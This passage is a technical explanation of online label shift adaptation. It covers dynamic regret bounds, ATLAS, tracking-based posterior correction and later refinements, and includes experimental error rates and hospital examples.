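Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, therefore use dynamic regret, which compares the algorithm with the best model for each round. No method can keep this small if the class shares change arbitrarily, so the guarantee depends on how much they move in total:

$$V_T=\sum_{t=2}^T\sum_y|q_t(y)-q_{t-1}(y)|$$

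If one of two classes rises steadily from 10% to 30% of the data, $V_T$ is 0.4, counting the change in both classes. If its share jumps between 10% and 30% every day for 100 days, $V_T$ is about 40.

Bai and colleagues prove that the total dynamic regret of their method grows no faster than $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to constants, and that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The regret per round is then at most on the order of $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$, the cube root of the average change per round. The error of the best window in the earlier calculation also grows with the cube root of the daily change. In effect, the method is guaranteed the same rate as a well-chosen window, without knowing the speed of change in advance.

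ATLAS retrains the classifier itself. Each round, it estimates the current class shares with BBSE, reweights the labelled source data, and takes one gradient descent step on the reweighted loss. Larger steps suit faster changes, so ATLAS runs several copies of the classifier, with step sizes that double from one copy to the next. It gives more weight to the copies with lower estimated loss so far. Nine copies are enough for 10,000 rounds.

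The table shows average error rates on artificial data, with 100 unlabelled examples in each of 10,000 rounds.

| Method | Slow linear change | Sine wave | Periodic jumps | Fast random jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 7.87% | 7.34% | 7.87% | 7.79% |
| Follow the history | 4.70% | 6.36% | 6.50% | 6.60% |
| ATLAS | 5.44% | 5.75% | 4.27% | 4.04% |

ATLAS clearly beat the simple average when the shares changed quickly, but did worse when they changed slowly. When the shares jumped periodically, a version that reused data from the same phase of earlier cycles cut the error from 4.27% to 3.39%, while one that used a recent window raised it to 4.68%. A hospital with a winter peak may well estimate this January's shares better from last January's data than from last month's.

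Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, reach a guarantee of the same order without retraining. They treat the one-round BBSE estimates as noisy estimates of the changing class shares, and track those shares with an algorithm that combines running averages started at different times. The algorithm relies on long averages while the shares are stable and shifts to short ones after a jump. They then use the tracked shares for posterior correction. The classifier can be any model that outputs probabilities, because the theory no longer needs the loss to be convex in the model's parameters.

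In their 2023 experiments, the methods received 10 unlabelled examples in each of 1,000 rounds. On CIFAR-10 with random jumps, the method had an error of 10%, compared with 11% for both follow the history and a fixed window, and 16% for the unadapted classifier. Under smooth sine-wave changes, all three adaptive methods had an error of 11%. Adapting at all therefore mattered more than the choice of window.

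Better tracking could still reduce error substantially. A classifier given the true shares in each round had an error of 5.4% under the random jumps. Baby and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no method can close such gaps in the worst case, but shifts with a known pattern may be easier to track.

They also consider the case where labels arrive after each prediction, as when biopsy results come back later. The team can then retrain on all past patients, weighting each patient by the current share of their class divided by its share when they arrived. A variant that keeps training one model on class-balanced samples and corrects its outputs ran 5 to 15 times faster with similar accuracy.

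### What the guarantees leave out

Regret is a sum or an average over the whole period, so a method can have low regret and still fail badly for a while. If an outbreak adds 20 percentage points to the error for ten days, the yearly average rises by only about half a point. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) makes this objection and instead evaluates whether a method satisfies an error limit at each step. It also proves that persistent shifts make total regret grow in proportion to time, so average regret never falls to zero.

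The regret bounds also assume label shift in every round. If the hospital changed its scanner halfway through the year, an online method's prevalence estimate would move smoothly to 22% and stay there.

Later work has mostly refined the tracking. *Optimistic Online Mirror Descent for Bridging Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023) derives a guarantee for online label shift from a more general theory, again using BBSE estimates as input. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (2025) combines the predictions of copies of a learner started at different times, which improved every learner it was applied to. It leaves learning with limited feedback to future work.

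In *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, Hu and Barria (2025) turn EM into an online method that updates a running estimate of the class shares with each new example. A prior distribution, which the method adjusts as it goes, keeps the estimate stable when classes are rare. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the online version's estimated shares were up to 12% closer to the truth than those of earlier methods, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the batch version's were up to 40% closer. In their analysis, they find a trade-off between how quickly the online estimate converges and how precise it becomes, much like the trade-off in choosing a window. Because the method relies on the classifier's probabilities, poor calibration can bias it, as it can ordinary EM.
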